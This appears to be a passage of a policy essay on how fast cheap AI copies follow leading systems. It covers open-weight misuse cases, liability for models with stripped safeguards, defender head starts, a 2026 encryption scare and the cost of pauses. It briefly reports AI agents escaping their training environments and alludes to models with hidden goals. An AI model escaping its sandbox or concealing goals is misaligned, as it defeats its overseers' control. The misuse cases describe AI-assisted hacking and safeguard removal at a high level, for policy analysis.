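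*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that using one algorithm for all decisions in a field such as hiring or lending is less of a problem than critics suppose. That is reasonable for hiring, where one good algorithm may be fairer than ten bad ones, but it is less reassuring when a second system is meant to catch the first one's errors. All these experiments tested ordinary questions and predictions, so they don't show that models would share a dangerous goal or help each other hide one. But they are a good reason not to count a hundred descendants of the same few models as a hundred independent checks.

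### The case for letting it spread

Wide access to a model makes accidents more likely, but by the same arithmetic it also makes someone more likely to find the model's faults. If each outside researcher has a 2% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred researchers working independently will notice it. A leader that keeps its best system private gets help only from the few outsiders it invites.

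Having cheap systems everywhere also makes it harder for anyone to seize power, because their opponents have the same systems. People who think permanent tyranny is worse than frequent accidents can reasonably accept many accidents to avoid it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed that openness could stop a small group from monopolizing the benefits of AI. But his main worry was that it would also make the race between developers closer, so that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. He favored partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its goals. A developer can publish its safety research and plans without publishing its model's weights, which provides some of the benefits of openness without giving everyone a copy of the model.

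In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people are freer and safer where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He wants to speed up defensive technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as secure software, air filtration and early detection of new diseases. His plan is a good answer to Bostrom's easy nukes where such defenses exist. Cheap AI could help build them, and people can already use it to find flaws in their own software or, as Hugging Face did, to help fend off an attack.

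An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so defenders have to fix them all, and cheap AI doesn't install the repairs. A hospital with old equipment may learn about a hundred flaws but have the staff to fix only three. Whether the spread of cheap AI favors defenders therefore depends a lot on how much time they have to prepare before attackers get the same tools.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely on resilience rather than try to stop AI from spreading. They expect society to take decades to adopt AI fully, which would leave time to adjust. They point out that a model can't easily distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for a scam, so the better defenses are often elsewhere, such as in email filters. They also warn that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points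 of failure. If a whole economy runs on one company's model, a single flaw, outage or change of policy affects everybody.

Recovering from harm without trying to prevent every case is the best approach to ordinary crime, and societies already manage crime this way. But it depends on being able to repair the damage, as banks do when they refund fraud victims, and nobody can undo a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for this approach is also much stronger if they are right that AI will spread slowly through the economy and won't suddenly become far more capable than people.

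Open models also have everyday benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and a customer can keep using a downloaded model if its developer goes bankrupt. *Beyond the Binary* cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the previous year's, with growing numbers of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also cites an estimate that open-source software of all kinds adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but there is little evidence about open AI models alone.

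### What people have done with cheap models

Nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack or a disaster on Bostrom's scale that depended on an open-weight or low-cost model. *Beyond the Binary*, published in July 2025, reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but warned that this didn't prove they were safe. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the models of that time, but much less about more capable ones.

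The documented harm to individuals is serious. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024. It said offenders seemed to have further trained freely available video models on real abuse. Most of the debate is about language models rather than video models, but these cases show how people can use open weights when no company is supervising their use.

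Criminals and spies have used open language models too, with less clear effects. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware sent plain-language instructions to Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder model, which turned them into commands for collecting information and copying documents from the victim's computer. The team linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. An ordinary program could have run the same commands, so the model may have added very little.

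Reports of misuse can also be wrong. In August 2025, the security company ESET said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study.

AI misuse kept growing in 2026, especially in hacking and sexual abuse material, and many incidents involved open-weight models. It is hard to know how many of these incidents would have happened without such models. A scammer who couldn't download one might have used a closed model or written the emails himself.

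Attackers have also used closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could describe the attack and close the accounts because Claude ran on Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, perhaps nobody would have known AI was involved. Public records therefore probably undercount misuse of open models more than misuse of closed ones.

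### Who answers for an altered copy?

Suppose a company publishes a model, and a stranger removes its safeguards and uploads the result under a new name. A hosting business runs it for paying customers, one of whom uses it to steal a pensioner's savings. The thief is clearly responsible but may be abroad or have no money left. The stranger may be anonymous. The host and the developer can afford to compensate the pensioner, but each can say that somebody else did the harm.

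A developer can forbid some uses of its model in the license, but that rarely stops anyone. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the license forbade it. The license may let Meta sue the user, if Meta can find them, but it doesn't compensate a victim.

In the United States, a victim would mostly have to rely on general rules about negligence and defective products. In many states, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered its product after the sale, though this defense is often weaker if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. Every developer of open weights knows that people will remove the safeguards, so a victim could argue that the developer should have prepared for it. The developer could answer that a carmaker also knows some drivers will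 speed. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to altered AI models, and they may also disagree about whether free weights are a product.

The European Union has clearer rules, but they leave gaps. From 9 December 2026, its new product-liability law covers software and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market as its manufacturer. This would make the stranger in the example responsible, but someone would have to identify them. The law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, so it might not cover a hobbyist's altered model.

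The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars and takes far less computing power than that. The threshold sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model for customer service, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

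Making the original developer pay for harm caused by any model derived from its own would give victims someone to sue, but it might also stop companies with money to lose from releasing models openly. Open releases would be protected if only the final user had to pay, but many victims would get nothing. A compromise would hold developers responsible for failing to test what their model could do without its safeguards, and hosts responsible for ignoring obvious abuse. Victims would still have no one to sue if a thief ran an altered model on his own computer and nobody could find him.

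## What is the delay between the first system and its copies worth?

Even if nobody can reliably stop cheap copies or hold anyone accountable for them, people can still prepare before they arrive. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few closed systems, and the lag before copies have it gives everyone else some warning. A lag of three to seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but far too short to replace the world's encryption.

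### The adaptation window

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments can't keep an ability from spreading for long, because the cost of reaching any given level falls too fast. But the first system to reach that level shows what much cheaper systems will soon be able to do, and she wants governments to use the delay to prepare.

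*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent. People can prepare to avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterward. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, a company could cut off customers who try to break into networks, and a hospital could repair its software and keep backups in case the repairs fail.

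Suppose cheap copies arrive W months after defenders learn about a new ability, and a defense takes M months to put in place. People are then unprotected for M − W months, unless the defense is ready before the copies arrive. If the leader keeps the ability secret for two months, defenders have two months less to prepare.

### Defenders first

Anthropic tried to use this delay with its Mythos models. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but gave it to selected defenders instead of the public so that they could find and fix flaws first. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software Anthropic tried it on, including several major encryption libraries.

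If Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview in November, the defenders had about seven months before anyone could download an equally capable model. The delay was probably longer for hacking, where open models were further behind.

A head start is worth most to organizations that can act on it. A browser maker can repair a flaw and send the fix to its users automatically. A small water company may have no access to the restricted model and may install fixes a year late. It could even be worse off for a while, because attackers study published fixes to learn what the flaws were.

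Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an unnamed security researcher who uses leading models to see how AI is improving at finding vulnerabilities and manipulating people. He worried that limits on American models would make it harder for defenders to anticipate what was coming as Chinese models improved.

The restriction may also have kept less from attackers than it seemed to. Axios reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests, though Aisle was promoting its own product. If attackers can already find a flaw by other means, keeping Mythos from them doesn't give defenders extra time to fix it.

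### The encryption scare

In late 2026, AI companies found problems that would take much longer to fix than an ordinary bug. Much of today's encryption relies on methods, such as RSA, that a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one yet, but in 2024 the US standards agency NIST finalized replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a computer. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures that show who sent a message or made a software update.

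Anthropic had already reported in July that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, and found a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

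#### What Anthropic published

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time, leaving out less important factors, as:

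n^O(log n)

Here n is the size of each component of the lattice, and the number of components stays fixed. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of digits in this running time by about (9/8)², or 1.27, whereas it roughly doubles the number for the best earlier attacks. Larger components therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA get their security by adding more components while keeping n at 256. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

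CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the real standards. It also took the other papers as evidence in favor of encryption based on less structured lattices. Humans still have to check the mathematics. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that a computer has verified proofs of formal versions of the results, but only AI models have compared those formal versions with the papers.

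#### What officials are keeping secret

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They didn't name the systems. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA separately called the danger significant.

The NSA's warning was probably not about the four papers. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which Hindustan Times reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, quotes a US official as saying the warning concerned a different discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged, which is consistent with the official's account.

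Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then urged organizations to switch to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) sets no deadline and gives no details of any discovery. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and called it a big deal.

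The secret discovery probably exists, since three agencies and an executive briefed on it all say so, but its severity is unclear. It could be a practical attack on a rarely used method or a very expensive attack on a common one.

#### What people guessed

For two weeks before the papers came out, people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA, and Elon Musk repeated the rumor. Martin calls these claims false, and Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said Anthropic's result didn't concern RSA. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

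The NSA suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet. That would be strange advice if the agency thought someone had broken the whole method, though the secret discovery could in principle still involve RSA.

Kobeissi later complained that Anthropic had let an "uncontrolled fear cycle" develop and left outsiders to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to keep a result with no immediate consequences secret for so long. Two weeks is a short time for outsiders to examine four difficult papers, but Anthropic could have spent it telling people that the encryption they used was safe.

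### Five months against four years

Under American rules from June 2026, federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement. They have until the end of 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Canada's deadlines are 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest. The move takes years partly because many programs and devices contain their own encryption code, so someone has to update each one separately.

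The first American deadline was 49 months away in early December 2026. This table compares it with two easier jobs, whose durations are invented. A five-month window is in the middle of the range of current lags, and an eight-month window shows the effect of three extra months.

| What defenders have to do | Months needed | Months unprotected with a 5-month window | Months unprotected with an 8-month window |
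|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one flaw in a web browser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace old software across a group of hospitals | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Move a government's most important systems to new encryption | 49 | 44 | 41 |

Delaying the copies by three months helps the hospitals a lot, barely changes the result for encryption, and doesn't help the browser maker at all. Upgrading encryption in half the time would cut the unprotected period from 44 months to 19.5, so governments would gain much more from faster upgrades than from delaying the copies.

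If followers could find the secret flaw after closing a gap of three to seven months, they would find it between about March and July 2027, at least three years before the first deadline. They might take longer, because open models have been further behind on very hard mathematics than on most other tests. They could also find it sooner, because the companies must have made the discovery some time before the announcement.

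Few people seem to have compared the copying lag directly with migration times. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* argues that AI-assisted discovery could outpace national migration schedules, but it is about the speed of new research rather than the speed of copying. The American agencies came closer. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get these abilities and want to strengthen important systems before that happens, but they did not estimate how much time they have.

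The comparison can overstate the danger, because migration was already under way. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually alongside an older method so that an attacker would have to break both. Many old and specialized devices still have to migrate. The secret flaw may also take an impractical amount of computing to exploit.

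Some data needs protection long before the deadlines. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and upgrading a system doesn't protect the copies they already have. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organization is too late if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years migration takes, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, a hospital needs four years to migrate, and the old encryption lasts another 12. The records it sends in the last two years of the migration will become readable before their ten years are up.

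Cheaper models are already helping to find flaws in encryption. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum security technology, 25 of them critical. This isn't evidence that the models could invent a new mathematical attack, but attackers often don't need one, because a mistake in the code can expose the data even if the mathematics is sound.

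CIRG recommends building systems that let people replace an encryption method quickly, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. This would shorten both the current migration and the next one. A hospital that could change its encryption in three months might finish before copies of the first AI system arrived.

### What a pause costs

A leader can also use some of its lead for safety by pausing its work. Suppose it is three months (13 weeks) ahead and pauses for six weeks. If its followers keep advancing at their usual speed, its lead shrinks by 46%, to seven weeks.

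The cost is lower if followers depend on the leader. Let s be the share of their progress that comes from the leader's new outputs and stops when the leader stops:

lead lost = length of the pause × (1 − s)

| Share of followers' progress that depends on the leader | Lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 90% | 0.6 weeks | 12.4 weeks |

A six-week delay by the leader won't slow a follower immediately. A follower three months behind can spend those six weeks learning from a model the leader has already released. It runs out of material only later, because the leader's next model comes out six weeks late. If it relied completely on copying, it would then match that model six weeks late too, so the lag would still be three months, although the capability gap might shrink in the meantime.

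The size of s depends on who else is ahead. If only Anthropic pauses, Moonshot can allegedly still learn from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI and Google would keep advancing through their own research. If all the leaders paused together, each would lose much less than by pausing alone, because the copyists would slow down and the leaders' ranking would stay the same.

Around the start of December, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had postponed training its next state-of-the-art model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind at that time. A six-week delay would, at worst, reduce that gap to 51 days. Anthropic's lead over other American companies was so small that the delay could easily put it behind them.

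The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas and prepare data while a training run is postponed. The delay might set progress back two weeks if they use the time well, or more than six if the company has to wait for chips it had planned to use earlier.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader but lasted less than two weeks. Even if all progress had stopped, it would have used up only about 15% of a three-month lead. The pause was long enough for OpenAI to find and fix flaws in the environments its agents had escaped from. A pause of two or even six weeks is unlikely to solve a problem like detecting hidden goals, which researchers have studied for years.

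Anthropic's November pause stops it from releasing new advanced models but lets it continue its research. Copyists get no new Anthropic models to learn from, and defenders get more time if Anthropic tells them what the unreleased models can do. But the company gives up revenue, and outsiders know less about its best systems.

### When Fable 5 disappeared

People may also turn to other systems when a leading one is withheld. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the month it came out. Axios reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, arrived while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2 for matching systems like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

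The praise was partly premature. AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability a few weeks later and found it level with that of models four to seven months older. The praise also doesn't show that Fable 5's customers switched to GLM-5.2. Lisk's findings on OpenRouter suggest that most of them chose another closed model, but Lisk studied price changes, and customers may react differently when a model disappears altogether. For example, a company that has lost a closed model overnight has a good reason to keep an open one as a backup.

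Holding back a model is likely to work better when the model is far ahead of the alternatives. If a slightly worse open model is available, some users will use it instead and lose the better model's safeguards along with its extra ability.

### Which policies work under which forecast?

| Policy | If one system stays far ahead | If cheap copies follow within months |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Stops a thief from taking the whole lead, but also protects a leader that abuses its power | Prevents an early copy, until followers catch up by other means |
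| Staged access | Lets outsiders check the leader and reduces its exclusive power | Gives defenders a head start |
| Limits on open release | Do little, because open models are too far behind to matter | Lengthen the window if all the best open developers accept them |
| International agreement | Can reassure countries that might otherwise sabotage the leader | Can bind the few companies that train new models, but not everyone running old ones |
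| Stronger defenses | Help against accidents and weaker attackers, but less against the leader | Reduce the harm from every copy |

Securing weights is useful under both forecasts, because a theft can erase a lag of months. The leading companies have a lot left to do. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify it. Companies also have to protect what their models discover, because a spy who steals a secret method of breaking encryption doesn't need the model that found it.

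Staged access also helps in both cases, but a leader would need to choose different recipients for each. The leader should prepare for copies by giving early access to the organizations that repair widely used software. It should also include courts, legislatures and independent evaluators to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

Limits on open release are mainly a response to the forecast of many cheap copies. Americans are divided over these limits, partly because they disagree about how far behind China is. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it was arrogant to assume China had no better models than the ones it had released. Some people want to restrict powerful open models because nobody can recall them after release. Others fear that restrictions would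 leave Americans, including defenders, with worse tools while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

The measured lags support the second group on one point. In early December, the best American open model was almost three months behind the best Chinese one, so by that measure, stopping American companies from publishing weights would not have lengthened the window. If Chinese companies had stopped instead, the window would have been almost three months longer. Banning the use of Chinese weights in the United States might address worries about propaganda or security flaws in American products, but criminals elsewhere could still download the weights.

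Tse and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, basing the decision to publish a model's weights partly on how well society could cope with misuse. A developer could, for example, wait to publish until defenders had fixed the flaws its model can find. This is better than a permanent ban, but someone has to decide when the defenses are good enough, and a developer that makes money from publishing shouldn't decide alone.

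An international agreement could apply the same rule to American and Chinese companies. Governments could fairly easily check whether a company had published a model's weights, but would find it much harder to check whether it was secretly training a stronger one, so limits on publication are easier to enforce than limits on research. But an agreement that covered only publication could leave each government with powerful private systems, and it would do nothing to prevent the dangers of one dominant leader.

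Defenses need the least cooperation, and many are worth having even if both forecasts are wrong. A government that spends four years replacing its encryption and then learns that the secret discovery was minor will still be better protected against quantum computers. Those could break its old systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs against the new ones.
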